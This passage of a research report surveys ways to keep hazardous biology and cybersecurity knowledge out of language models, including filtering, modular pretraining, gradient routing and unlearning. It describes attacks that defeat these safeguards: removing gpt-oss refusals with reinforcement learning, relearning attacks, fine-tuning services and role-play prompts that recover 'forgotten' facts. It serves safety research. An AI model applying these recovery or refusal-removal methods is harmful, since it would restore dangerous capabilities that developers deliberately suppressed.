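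Two further results suggest that the training data is the cause. The Claude models did better on larger protein families, which would have supplied more examples. They could also predict proteins that first became public in August 2026, after their training data ended, so they had learned general patterns as well as individual sequences.

The gap first appeared in Opus 4.7 and was much larger in the newest models, which suggests that Anthropic found the data worth the computing time. It is less clear how much the data helps working scientists. Mythos 5.1 designed proteins for 12 targets, and nearly half of its designs attached to them, compared with a usual rate of 10 to 15 per cent, but it had access to specialist design programs. Губайловский reports in *Claude и ChatGPT только начали работать с белками и уже бросили вызов* that OpenAI's models have also designed proteins, some of which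 laboratories have tested. Tu found no sign that OpenAI had trained its models on large numbers of sequences. Such training may therefore improve protein design without being necessary for it.

Protein data also illustrates the policy Wei defends. Fable 5 passes requests about molecular design, which Anthropic considers dual-use, to a weaker model, so Anthropic appears to have trained its models on relevant data while restricting who can use the results. Tu's test included no viral proteins, so it can't show whether Anthropic left those out of the training data.

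### O'Brien's replies to Wei

O'Brien welcomed Wei's account but wanted more evidence before anyone changed their mind. Wei did not say how far dangerous abilities had fallen compared with related useful ones, or whether Anthropic had used a simple list of banned words or a multi-stage filter. It was also unclear whether the tests resembled textbook questions or real laboratory tasks, and whether Anthropic had run the broader experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones. Outsiders can seldom check such things. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told Goldman that AI companies hide the details of pretraining because of competition and the risk of copyright claims.

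O'Brien also asked what Anthropic had put in place of the documents it removed. If a developer removes a twelfth of the data, mostly biology, the model trains on less biology of every kind and may do worse on harmless questions for that reason alone. O'Brien's team filled the gap by repeating general biology documents, and found that this repaired most of the damage to harmless knowledge. The filtered models did not do notably worse on a test of college-level biology. If Anthropic did not do the same, its experiments may have exaggerated how much filtering damages harmless knowledge. But Wei was at least as concerned with professional research as with college biology, and a multiple-choice test barely measures a model's ability to help with that research.

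O'Brien also proposed avoiding much of the trade-off by pretraining one model on filtered data and then branching it into two versions. The general version would go to more than 99 per cent of users and might have a first-year doctoral student's level of biology knowledge. The specialist version would be trained further on the documents the filter had removed, and only registered users, such as biologists, could use it.

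Anthropic argues that filtering is too blunt because a developer who wants one model with advanced virology knowledge and one without it must train two models, which is prohibitively expensive at the frontier. It is also experimenting with ways to make knowledge removable from a single model. A developer could also train one model on the filtered data, then train a copy of it further on the removed documents. This would be much cheaper than two full runs. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed about a twelfth of the documents, so if those were of average length, training the copy on all of them would add about a twelfth to the cost of pretraining. The developer would also have to repeat the later stages of training and the safety tests for the copy.

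It is unclear whether a specialist model that learns virology last would be as good as one that learned it throughout training. The fine-tuning experiment in *Deep Ignorance* doesn't settle this, because it used only 300 million tokens of biology papers, probably less than one per cent of what the filter had removed. To find out, someone would have to train a large model on all the data the filter removed.

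### Stolen weights and open weights

Branching would make the most difference if someone stole the weights. A thief could escape the safeguards as easily as a user of an open-weight model. Since Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, stealing either one would give a thief the biology that Anthropic reserves for vetted scientists. With branching, a thief who took the general version would get much less, and the developer could keep the specialist version on fewer machines under tighter security.

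The risk of theft can change which choice is better in the earlier illustration, which used invented numbers. With a removal cost of 5 and a harm of 50, the developer of a closed model did better to include the data. If theft makes the harm unavoidable, as an open release would, excluding the data is better once the chance of theft exceeds about 22 per cent. If the harm is 500, a 2 per cent chance is enough. The case for guarding use therefore depends on the developer's security. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, partly to improve "the security guarding its model weights".

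Distillation, or training a copy of a model on its answers, is a slower kind of leak. Anthropic warns that people who distill Claude can release the copy without adequate safeguards, and it has made some common distillation techniques harder. Its classifiers also help by keeping research biology out of Fable's answers.

The developer of an open-weight model has to assume that nobody will use the guards. Wallace and colleagues removed gpt-oss's refusals almost completely with a short course of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. The model kept its general abilities. They used versions altered in this way to estimate the danger of releasing gpt-oss. OpenAI released the model because the altered version was only slightly more dangerous than open-weight models already available. The team cautioned that a series of releases, each slightly more capable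 than the last, could still reach a dangerous level.

Wei's arguments about search and reconstruction also apply to open-weight models, so they weaken the case for filtering those models' training data but provide no alternative. O'Brien now accepts much of this, and wrote in autumn 2026 that filtering alone is not enough to make open-weight models safe, because attackers can fine-tune them on the missing material or put it in the prompt. O'Brien also worried that *Deep Ignorance* had painted "a too rosy picture". O'Brien still expects aggressive filtering to work for a time, but wants open-weight developers to invest immediately in methods that stop a released model from learning dangerous knowledge or reasoning about it. O'Brien expects developing these methods to be a very hard scientific problem.

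## The case for training models so that knowledge can be removed later

Filtering and guarding are both used with ordinary pretraining, in which any document can change nearly every weight. Some researchers want to change pretraining itself. If a model stored what it learned from virology papers in a known part of its weights, the developer could train on the papers and later delete that part if the knowledge turned out to be dangerous.

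The removal cost R in the earlier illustration would then be close to zero. Including the data would be the better choice no matter how likely it was to prove harmful, as long as the developer discovered the harm in time and nobody else had the weights. Whether R can fall that far depends on how completely the deletion works and how much it damages the rest of the model.

### Gradient routing

Most of this work builds on *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024). Ordinary training computes the gradient by working backwards from the loss through the network's layers. Cloud and colleagues multiply this backward signal by numbers that depend on the text. A one lets the signal reach a part of the network and a zero blocks it, so the developer decides which weights a passage can change. The forward calculation stays the same, so the whole network still helps predict the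 next token.

They used this in a procedure called Expand, Route, Ablate:

1. The developer adds extra neurons to some layers. A neuron is a small unit with its own weights, whose output feeds into later calculations.
2. The developer trains the model from scratch. On chosen tokens in the forget set, the original neurons in those layers learn slowly or not at all, so most of the learning happens in the extra ones.
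3. The developer deletes the extra neurons, then trains the model briefly on the retain set to repair the damage.

The team tried this on a model of 28 million parameters trained on children's stories. The forget set was every story that mentioned a tree, forest or woodland, which was a fifth of the total. When all these stories were labelled, filtering was the most resistant to retraining. Gradient routing did about as well as RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal activity on forget-set text.

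Gradient routing removed knowledge more effectively than filtering when the team withheld some of the labels. A filter lets unlabelled forest stories through, and the model learns from them. The routed model was trained on the same stories but lost more of its ability to predict such text than the filtered model did, even after the team retrained it on 64 forest stories. However, it also became worse at predicting other stories, and this loss grew with the amount of text routed.

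Cloud and colleagues attribute the result to what they call absorption. Training on labelled stories first builds useful features in the extra neurons. Those neurons also respond to similar stories without labels and supply much of the right prediction, which leaves less error for the other neurons to learn from. In another experiment, the team routed a single word, "California", to one position in a model's internal activity. Afterwards, the words most closely tied to that position included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, even though the team hadn't routed them.

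The team's largest test used a model of 0.7 billion parameters and routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", to reserved neurons. Deleting those neurons at first raised the loss more on ordinary web text (by 1.94) than on hazardous biology text (by 1.69). Brief training on web text repaired most of this damage. After the team had also retrained the model on two biology examples, its loss was still 0.18 above the starting point on biology, compared with 0.03 on web text. Some of the removal therefore lasted, although retraining on only two examples is a very weak attack.

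### Selective Gradient Masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) presents Selective Gradient Masking, a method meant to reduce the damage. It works on the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, which consists of a stack of blocks. In each block, attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a layer of neurons then processes each token separately. The method reserves a few heads and neurons in every block for the forget set. In the team's larger test, it reserved one of 32 heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each block.

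The developer sorts the training text into three groups. Only text that a classifier has labelled with confidence gets special treatment.

| Training text | Forward pass | Backward pass | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as forget set | Whole network active | Gradients of all unreserved weights set to zero | Reserved only |
| Labelled as retain set | Reserved weights set to zero | Normal | Unreserved only |
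| Unlabelled | Whole network active | Normal | Both |

For a forget-set passage, the training step from the start of the report becomes

θ_reserved ← θ_reserved − η∇L(θ), while θ_unreserved stays the same.

Switching off the reserved weights during training on retain-set text trains the rest of the network to work without them. After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero.

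Cloud's version blocks the backward signal, which also distorts the gradients of weights further back. Shilov and colleagues compute every gradient normally and then discard the ones they don't want. In their comparison on Wikipedia, a model trained with Cloud's method only reached roughly the level that a filtered model had reached after a fifth of its training.

To measure how much unlabelled text leaks into the unreserved weights, the researchers trained a model of 64 million parameters on stories in English and Spanish, then tried to remove the Spanish. In one run they left about 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled, a fifth of the total. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had read only 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than one per cent had leaked. Leakage fell as they increased the model's size from 8 million to 64 million parameters.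 They also found that unlabelled Spanish would mostly change the reserved weights, which is direct evidence for absorption.

The team's second test was harder, because biology overlaps with medicine and chemistry, whereas Spanish is easy to tell from English. They trained 254-million-parameter models on English Wikipedia, where biology articles made up 3.7 per cent of the text. They compared their method with a weak filter, which dropped the biology articles, and a strict one, which also dropped medicine, chemistry and earth science.

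The table gives each result as a compute penalty. A penalty of 38 per cent means the model did only as well as an ordinary model trained with 38 per cent less compute. A negative penalty means it did better than the ordinary model.

| | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, earth science | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective Gradient Masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |
| Weak filter | about 95% | 7% | −10% |
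| Strict filter | about 95% | 67% | −15% |

The filtered models improved on general subjects because the team used the compute saved by filtering to train them on more text about those subjects. Masking removed slightly more biology knowledge than either filter and preserved more of the neighbouring sciences than the strict filter. A developer who cared mainly about medicine and chemistry would still prefer the weak filter, which removed nearly as much biology knowledge as masking.

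The team then fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it matched an ordinary model on biology. This took 50 steps for the model treated with RMU, 325 for the weakly filtered model, and 350 for both the masked and strictly filtered models. The masked model might have relearned slowly because it was a slightly worse model, so the team repeated the test against filtered models that they had stopped training early, at about the same general ability. The masked model recovered faster than the weakly filtered one at first, then took about as long to finish. Masking therefore seems to resist relearning about as well as filtering.

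Another of the team's results is less encouraging for anyone who wants two good models from one run. With the settings behind these figures, the model was poor at biology even before deletion, with a penalty of 85 per cent, as expected when labelled biology articles could change only a tiny part of the network. When the team reserved more neurons and let biology articles change some shared weights, the penalty was 30 per cent before deletion and 88 per cent after it. A vetted biologist would still get a weaker model than ordinary training would have produced, and the public version would have slightly more biology knowledge than a filtered model.

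### Several switches in one model

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, designed their method for serving several kinds of user. This is the research, by the company AE Studio with Anthropic, that Anthropic presents as an off switch for dual-use knowledge. It adds a small module to each layer of the network for each sensitive subject. If x is the input to a layer, its output is

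core(x) + m₁·module₁(x) + m₂·module₂(x) + …

The core is always active, and each m is a switch set to 1 or 0. When the model trains on a virology paper, the core and the virology module both contribute to the prediction, and the module always learns from it. In the main experiments, Roland and colleagues froze the core's weights on only about half of such batches, chosen at random, although Anthropic describes these weights as frozen during such training.

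The researchers let some of the knowledge into the core because doing so can produce a better specialist version. They score each model by its compute ratio. A score of 0.9 on some kind of text means that the model predicts that text as well as an ordinary model did after 90 per cent of its training. In a test on children's stories, always freezing the core gave a score of 0.88 on topics the model was meant to keep and 0.69 on topics it was meant to lose. Never freezing it raised these scores to 1.04 and 0.89. Scores on removed topics stay well above zero because even a model that has never read a story about aliens can predict most of the words in one. A developer has to choose how much leakage to accept in return for a better specialist version.

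The same test shows how deletion changes what a model writes. The team gave a model the opening of a story in which a boy wakes to a strange whirring noise. With the module for alien encounters switched on, the model wrote that the boy met a small glowing alien. With the module off, it wrote that he saw tiny robots working in the fields. A model trained without any alien stories also wrote about a robot.

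For a more realistic test, they trained models of 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text and 160 million of specialist text. The specialist text covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a rare programming language that stood in for specialised code. Each of the four subjects had a module that could be kept or deleted, so one training run gave 16 possible versions. Filtering needs a separate run for each version, so producing the five versions they compared took five times the compute. Deleting a module removed about as much knowledge as filtering did, and general ability stayed close to that of an ordinary model. With the virology module on, the model scored about 0.98 on virology, which is much better for the specialist user than the result from Selective Gradient Masking.

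The team then tried to restore each missing subject by fine-tuning on about half a million tokens of it, repeated up to 200 times. The modular model resisted this about as well as the filtered one. The same fine-tuning reversed most of the effect of an unlearning method that trains a finished model to make near-random predictions on the forget set. This attack used only about a six-hundredth of the text that O'Brien and colleagues used against their filtered models. Roland and colleagues expect a larger attack to recover some ability even from filtered models.

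Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The modular models stayed close to the filtered ones at every size, and the difference between kept and removed subjects grew with size. The team suggests that small models mostly learn general features of language, which carry over to any subject, while larger ones learn more that is specific to virology or nuclear physics. They had the resources for only one run at each of the two largest sizes. The 5-billion-parameter model did better on virology than the trend predicted, which they attribute to a change in how they combined the gradients.

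A simpler method matched the modules on most measures. The developer trains a model on filtered data, freezes it, and trains a small add-on called a LoRA adapter for each sensitive subject. This is a form of the branching that O'Brien proposed, but it takes less compute. It did worse than the modules when the team switched on several adapters together, because the adapters interfered with one another and the modules did not.

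Adapters also did worse than the modular model when labels were incomplete. When the team withheld half the labels from 400-million-parameter models, the modular model scored 0.60 on the removed subjects, where lower is better, while filtering and adapters both scored 0.85. A developer with reliable labels could therefore get most of the benefit from adapters, and the case for gradient routing depends largely on how many dangerous documents a real classifier misses.

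How well the method works also depends on which documents go unlabelled. Roland and colleagues withheld labels without regard to content, so the unlabelled virology papers resembled the labelled ones. A real classifier is more likely to miss unusual documents, and the virology module may absorb less from those. The Wikipedia experiment is closer to real conditions because its labels came from an imperfect classifier and articles on other subjects contained some biology.

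### Removing a single source

Four subjects are enough for some access tiers, but not for a developer who may have to remove any one of millions of documents. An older idea is to train separate components on separate data. For example, SISA, a 2021 method that Cloud and colleagues discuss as related work, divides the data among several independent models and combines their predictions. Dropping one model removes everything learned from its share of the data, because no other model trained on that share. The drawback is that each model learns from only a fraction of the data.

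Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) argue in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* that more recent language models with a separate component for each data source have a similar weakness. These models need more parameters for every source, and their components can't learn jointly from all the data. In the researchers' own design, each layer has 500 shared neurons and a pool of 8,000 others. A random-number generator seeded with a document's title picks 100 neurons from the pool, and training on the document updates these and the shared neurons. If a fact appears in only one document, the neurons picked for that document learn it first, because training on other documents keeps disturbing the shared neurons. The shared neurons learn facts that recur in many documents.

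Ghosal and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model this way on about six million Wikipedia articles. When they switched off an article's neurons, the model mostly lost the facts found only in that article and kept those that other articles also contained, much like a model retrained without the article. Two ordinary unlearning methods damaged both kinds of fact at about the same rate.

With this design, a developer doesn't have to decide before training which articles may need to be removed. But it is less useful for hazardous knowledge. Information about how viruses spread that appears in thousands of papers would be stored in the shared neurons, which no switch controls. The developer could treat all virology as one source, but would then have to choose the subject before training. The team did something similar with the Harry Potter books, and the removal withstood a relearning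 attack that undid ordinary unlearning in fewer than ten steps.

Switching an article off also differs from deleting it. The articles share one pool of neurons, and each uses 1.25 per cent of it. Permanently setting the neurons of 100 articles to zero would remove about 70 per cent of the pool, along with much of what the model knew about millions of other articles. The developer of a closed model can instead leave the neurons alone and never activate a switched-off article's combination. In an open-weight model this would only suppress the knowledge, because anyone who had the weights and knew the title could activate the combination again.

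*Pristine Models* (Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to an image generator, which has a detachable branch for forbidden things. From a photograph of a rifle on sand, the detachable branch learns about the rifle, and a shared branch learns about the sand and the light. In one test, a model trained on everything produced a recognisable forbidden object 56 per cent of the time when asked for one. With its detachable branch removed, the new model almost never did, and its other images were better than those of a model trained only on permitted pictures. The developer has to list the forbidden things before training, and the team accepts that anything identified later will still need unlearning.

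### Distilling an unlearned model

A developer may also want to remove knowledge from a model that went through ordinary pretraining. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first tested whether changing such a model's behavior is enough to do this. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone, then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its predictions almost matched the English-only model's, even on Korean text. When they then trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster, because its weights still contained knowledge of Korean that its outputs had stopped showing.

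A third model, trained from random weights to copy the same predictions, was about as slow to learn Korean as the model trained only on English. The distillation result mentioned earlier was similar, with an unlearned model as the teacher. A developer can therefore turn suppression into removal by unlearning first and then training a fresh model on the unlearned model's outputs.

Training from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried starting from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

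θ_start = (1 − α)θ_unlearned + αβN

N is a set of random numbers, β sets their size, and α sets how much of the copy's old weights is replaced, from none at zero to all at one. The developer then trains the damaged copy to imitate the unlearned model until the copy recovers its useful abilities. More damage makes the hidden knowledge harder to bring back, but recovery takes longer. At the strongest setting, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, and used 60 to 80 per cent of the compute that retraining took.

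This method saves more on labels than on compute. Retraining with a filter means checking all the pretraining data, whereas this method needed labels for only 0.01 per cent of it. But if a frontier run costs between $500 million and $2 billion, as estimated earlier, the same proportions would put the repair at between $300 million and $1.6 billion. That is not "much less compute than retraining", so the method does not make inclusion reversible in the strict sense. It makes more sense for a developer who already plans to distill a large model into a smaller one that is cheaper to run, because unlearning the large model first would add little to the cost.

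The method worked less well on a model that others had pretrained. Lee and colleagues applied it to Gemma-2-2B, an open-weight model from Google, to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. It made both harder to relearn, but the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell by nearly 5 per cent. Other methods had a similar trade-off. The researchers think they trained the copy too little, since they used only 0.015 per cent as much text as the original pretraining.

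### Deciding after training

The best argument for removable knowledge is that it lets a developer postpone the decision about what to leave out. If a model's knowledge of virology is in a separate module, the developer can test the finished model with and without it, and can then delete the module instead of paying for another training run.

Developers lose the chance to remove knowledge once they release a model's weights, so Roland and colleagues suggest deleting the dual-use modules first. The released model would then have much the same strengths and weaknesses as one trained on filtered data.

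A developer that keeps its model weights private has to worry about theft. The cheapest way to serve many kinds of user is to run one complete model and turn modules on or off for each request, but a thief who took that model could turn every module on. The developer could instead delete the modules from the copies that serve the public and keep a few complete copies under tighter security. Each module in the 5-billion-parameter model had about 350 million parameters, so the separation is technically simple. But running two sets of models would bring back some of the expense that a single model was meant to avoid.

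Removable modules also help only with dangers that someone foresaw. A developer with modules for virology and nuclear physics who later becomes worried about a branch of chemistry has no module to delete for it. Adding modules would cover more possibilities, and in the test on children's stories, Roland and colleagues went from 4 removable topics to 20 without making the model noticeably worse at the rest, although removal became somewhat less complete. But someone still has to name each subject and label enough text for its module to specialise.

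Nobody has published a test of these methods near the size of a frontier model. The largest modular model was trained on about 100 billion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that took 3 × 10²¹ operations, roughly one thirty-thousandth of a frontier run. The trend up to that size is favourable, but it is a trend in how well models predict text, and it doesn't show whether a model without its virology module could still help someone in a laboratory. Roland and colleagues don't know how later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, would affect the separation. Those stages might teach the core some of what the developer had confined to a module.

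Anthropic has not used the method in any Claude model and isn't sure it ever will. Roland and colleagues expect that building it into a commercial training system would take considerable work and add complexity that developers may prefer to avoid. Some dangerous abilities may also overlap so much with general knowledge that no method can separate them. Deleting a module would then leave most of the dangerous ability in the core, unless the developer had moved so much biology into the module that the public version was of little use to biologists.

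## Whether unlearning removes knowledge or hides it

Nearly every model in use went through ordinary pretraining and has no modules to delete, so a developer who wants to undo training on some of the data has to apply an unlearning algorithm to the finished weights. In most tests so far, much of the knowledge was still in the weights afterwards. If these algorithms did remove knowledge, the removal cost R would be small even without modular training, because they use a tiny fraction of the compute that pretraining takes.

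### Four unlearning algorithms

Gradient ascent runs ordinary training backwards, moving the weights to raise the loss on the forget set:

θ ← θ + η∇L_forget(θ)

Each step makes the unwanted text less probable. That probability can keep shrinking towards zero, so the loss has no upper limit and the algorithm has no natural stopping point. If the developer runs it for too long, the model also loses its other abilities.

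Gradient difference tries to prevent this by training on the retain set at the same time. It minimises

−L_forget(θ) + λL_retain(θ)

where λ sets how much the retain set counts. The first term still has no limit, so the developer has to choose λ and the number of steps carefully.

Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, puts a brake on the first term. Let r be the probability that the current model gives to a forget-set passage, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. NPO minimises the average over the forget set of

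(2/β) log(1 + r^β)

where β is a setting. At the start r is 1, and NPO pushes the probability down exactly as hard as gradient ascent does. With β = 1, the push has fallen to about 2 per cent of its initial strength by the time the passage is a hundredth as probable as it was. This makes NPO less destructive, but it also means that the pressure fades once the text has become improbable, whatever is left in the weights.

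Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) works on the model's internal activity instead of its predictions. At a chosen layer, the model represents each token t as a long list of numbers, h(t). RMU fixes a random direction u in advance and minimises

Σ ‖h(t) − c·u‖² + α Σ ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

The first sum runs over forget-set tokens and pulls their activations towards one meaningless point, c·u. The second runs over retain-set tokens and keeps their activations near h₀(t), their values in the original model. The coefficient α sets the balance between the two sums. Later layers then receive noise when the text is about viruses and nearly normal activations otherwise.

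These objectives set targets for the model's predictions or internal activity, not for what the weights contain, and training finds some change in the weights that meets those targets. Erasing the facts would meet them, but so would adding a mechanism that detects the subject and prevents a correct answer, which may need a much smaller change.

### Telling recovery from fresh learning

Suppose an unlearned model scores 25 per cent on a biology test, then 60 per cent after further training on biology papers. It may have recovered what it used to know, or it may have learned the material again. A model retrained from scratch without the forget set has nothing to recover, so researchers can give it the same further training and compare:

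hidden knowledge = unlearned model's score after further training − retrained model's score after the same training

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, made this comparison with image classifiers, programs that name what a picture shows. After unlearning, the classifiers were right about roughly 50 per cent of the forgotten pictures. A classifier retrained without those pictures also got about 50 per cent, presumably because many of them resemble pictures it had seen. The researchers then trained the unlearned classifiers further on the retain set alone, which contains none of the forgotten pictures, and their accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose to nearly 100 per cent. The retrained classifier stayed at 50 per cent after the same further training, so the unlearned classifiers' gain came from information that unlearning had left in the weights. Accuracy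 recovered in this way with a wide variety of unlearning methods.

That result is the cleanest of its kind, but a classifier that has memorised particular pictures differs greatly from a language model that learned virology from thousands of papers. Large language models are too expensive to retrain for a single experiment, so researchers usually control the training text instead. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, split the facts a model should have lost into two groups, chosen so that nobody could guess the second from the first. They then trained the unlearned model on the first group and tested it on the second. Accuracy returned to 88 per cent of its level before unlearning.

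That was in October 2024, and the method they attacked most successfully might have improved since. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of test on Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta. One forget set consists of twentieth-century events and their years. RMU cut the model's accuracy on these from 68.4 to 33.0 per cent. After the team trained the model on four fifths of the dates, it scored 64.3 per cent on the remaining fifth. Learning the year of one event gives almost no information about the year of another, so the model must have kept most of the dates.

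### Text that restores forgotten facts

An attacker doesn't need the missing facts, or even text on the same subject, to recover what a model has unlearned. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, worked partly with TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Researchers like TOFU because no model can have learned about these authors anywhere else. They used gradient ascent to make a small model forget ten of the authors, then trained it on some of the forgotten questions, leaving out every question that mentioned the book "Le Petit Sultan". Asked to continue a list of its author's works, the original model gave that title and the unlearned model gave "Tensor Law". After the extra training, the model gave "Le Petit Sultan" again, which it could hardly have guessed.

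This attack recovered the missing names more than 70 per cent of the time when the unlearning had been light. Heavier unlearning made the names harder to recover. Longer training didn't always help the attacker. On TOFU, the success rate fell after about 40 steps.

The team also tested knowledge that a model had learned in pretraining. They took 70 questions from WMDP, removed the answer options, and had another language model score the replies. The original model's replies averaged 5.92. The extra training used general public text that contained none of the answers.

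| Algorithm | Score after unlearning | Score after further training |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1.67 | 5.20 |
| Gradient difference | 1.09 | 5.20 |
| NPO | 1.00 | 5.08 |

These scores probably overstate how much knowledge came back. The judge rated replies for relevance, and at least one unlearned model had been answering in broken fragments of words. Some of the gain may only mean that the model could write sentences again. The book title is better evidence, because a fluent model without the knowledge would get it wrong.

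Hu and colleagues chose training text related to the forgotten subject, on the theory that it would help the model recover what it had unlearned. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, dispute this. They re-examined the BLUR benchmark. The BLUR paper had concluded that recovery was stronger when the training text was closer in topic to the forgotten subject. But BLUR's training sets differed in size, so the models trained on close topics also got more updates. BLUR also measured recovery at only one point in training, although recovery rises and falls as training continues. When Yoon and colleagues trained every model for the same number of steps and recorded its highest recovery, most of the advantage of close topics disappeared. In a model that had unlearned Harry Potter, training on meaningless Latin filler text produced about as much recovery as training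 on descriptions of Harry.

They suspected that sentence form mattered more, and tested this on TOFU. The facts to recover were authors' full names. One training set asked other things about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other asked for full names, in the same wording, but about different authors whom the model had never unlearned. The team measured similarity of form by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one sentence into another:

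similarity = 1 − edits / length of the longer sentence

The same-wording set scored 0.45 and the same-author set 0.23, and the same-wording set recovered more names with all three unlearning methods tested. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on the same-author set recovered nothing, while a few updates on the same-wording set brought names back. Unlearning could have taught the model to avoid answering a certain kind of question, and the new examples could have taught it to answer them again. The result would be harder to explain if unlearning had erased the names, since the same-wording questions contained no information about the forgotten authors.

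Hu and colleagues point out that their attack could be carried out through the fine-tuning services that developers sell for closed models. A developer could screen customers' training data for dangerous subjects, but Yoon's result suggests that harmless data with the right sentence patterns would get through and still weaken the unlearning.

A model can recover even after unlearning seems to have made it collapse. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), Xu, Liu and colleagues gave a model called Yi-6B 100 unlearning requests in a row. Gradient ascent reduced its accuracy from 78.9 to 9.1 per cent on the forget set and from 65.5 to 6.2 per cent on the retain set. Brief fine-tuning then returned the scores to 80.0 and 65.0 per cent. Most of the model's ability on the retain set must have survived the collapse, because a short course of fine-tuning cannot teach a model everything else it knew.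 The recovery on the forget set would prove little on its own, because Xu and colleagues often trained on the forget set itself and the model could have learned it afresh.

At six times the learning rate, accuracy fell to zero on both sets and recovered to only about 2 per cent. Xu and colleagues reserve the term "irreversible forgetting" for lasting loss on the forget set alone, so it does not apply here, where the algorithm ruined the whole model. NPO did less damage at the same learning rate, but it also left the model worse on both sets.

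### Recovering answers with prompts

Most users of a closed model can't train it, but anyone can try a different prompt. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often a model recovered supposedly forgotten knowledge when the prompt stressed a question's key words. The rates averaged between 30.7 and 54.4 per cent across six unlearning methods, nearly twice the rates from an earlier approach that sampled many answers.

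A much larger figure circulated at the end of 2026, after Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) publicised a study by researchers at Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on TOFU and used four methods to make it forget two of the authors described in that dataset. A second language model then wrote and revised prompts in eight styles, such as role-play and appeals to authority, meant to draw out the answers to 40 questions. The prompts succeeded 84.3 per cent of the time against RMU and 72.8 per cent against NPO, the most resistant of the four methods.

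The 84.3 per cent is the share of replies that an automated judge scored above 0.2 for leakage, on a scale from 0 to 1, not the share of knowledge recovered. The prompts succeeded 87.5 per cent of the time against the model that had not unlearned anything, so by this measure RMU made almost no difference.

But the study leaves out the most important comparison, which is with a model that never read about the two authors. Its main example is a question about where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born, and the answer, Kuwait City, is easy to guess from the name. Gupta and colleagues had a person check ten replies, and the person disagreed with the judge on three. In two of those, the model had given a plausible but wrong answer that the judge counted as a leak. The same four methods had also done well on a standard test of how closely an unlearned model's behaviour on the forget set matches that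 of a model trained without it, with one of them scoring 0.999 out of 1. If that test is reliable, a model that had never read about the authors might also have "leaked" fairly often. The study gives good reason to distrust tests in which each question is asked only once and politely, but it doesn't show how much of the 84.3 per cent was memory and how much was guessing.

### Why the knowledge comes back

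One explanation is that unlearning hardly moves the weights. Siddiqui and colleagues found that they could predict a model's resistance to relearning from its position relative to the original. They used the distance between the two sets of weights, ‖θ_unlearned − θ_original‖, and a property called linear mode connectivity. To test for this, a researcher mixes the two sets in varying proportions,

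θ_mix = (1 − a)θ_original + aθ_unlearned

and checks whether the model keeps working as a goes from 0 to 1. If it does, there is no barrier between the unlearned model and the original, and a little training in roughly the right direction can take it back. Xu and colleagues add that small changes to the last layers can ruin a model's predictions while the earlier layers go on representing the text much as before.

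Xiao and colleagues looked at which parts of the internal activity change. The numbers in h(t) are correlated, so a few directions, the dominant components, account for most of the variation between tokens, while many minor components each account for very little. Gradient ascent mostly changed the dominant components. Relearning then reversed more than 90 per cent of the change along many of them, but far less of the change along the minor ones.

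Their explanation is that the dominant components reflect patterns common to many texts, so almost any similar text will push them back into place. The minor components carry more of what is particular to one passage, and unlearning had left them largely alone. Using a linear approximation of training, they estimate the share of a change that an attacker reverses in T steps as

1 − exp(−kσ²T)

where σ² is the variance along that component and k is a constant. If one component has a hundredth of the variance of another, the attacker needs a hundred times as many steps to reverse the same share.

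The most direct evidence comes from comparing individual neurons in published unlearned models with those in the original models. Shone and Dunlap (2026) did this in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, which came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic. The unlearned models were supposed to have lost the knowledge tested by WMDP-Cyber, the cybersecurity counterpart of WMDP-Bio. They conclude that most of the unlearning methods appear to hide the knowledge, often through something like a backdoor, a mechanism that stays inactive until a certain kind of text triggers it.

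Shone and Dunlap also changed how they scored the test, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the work. When asked to choose A, B, C or D, some of the unlearned models did little better than the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The pair instead compared the probability that each model gave to the full text of each answer. By this measure, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had got right before unlearning.

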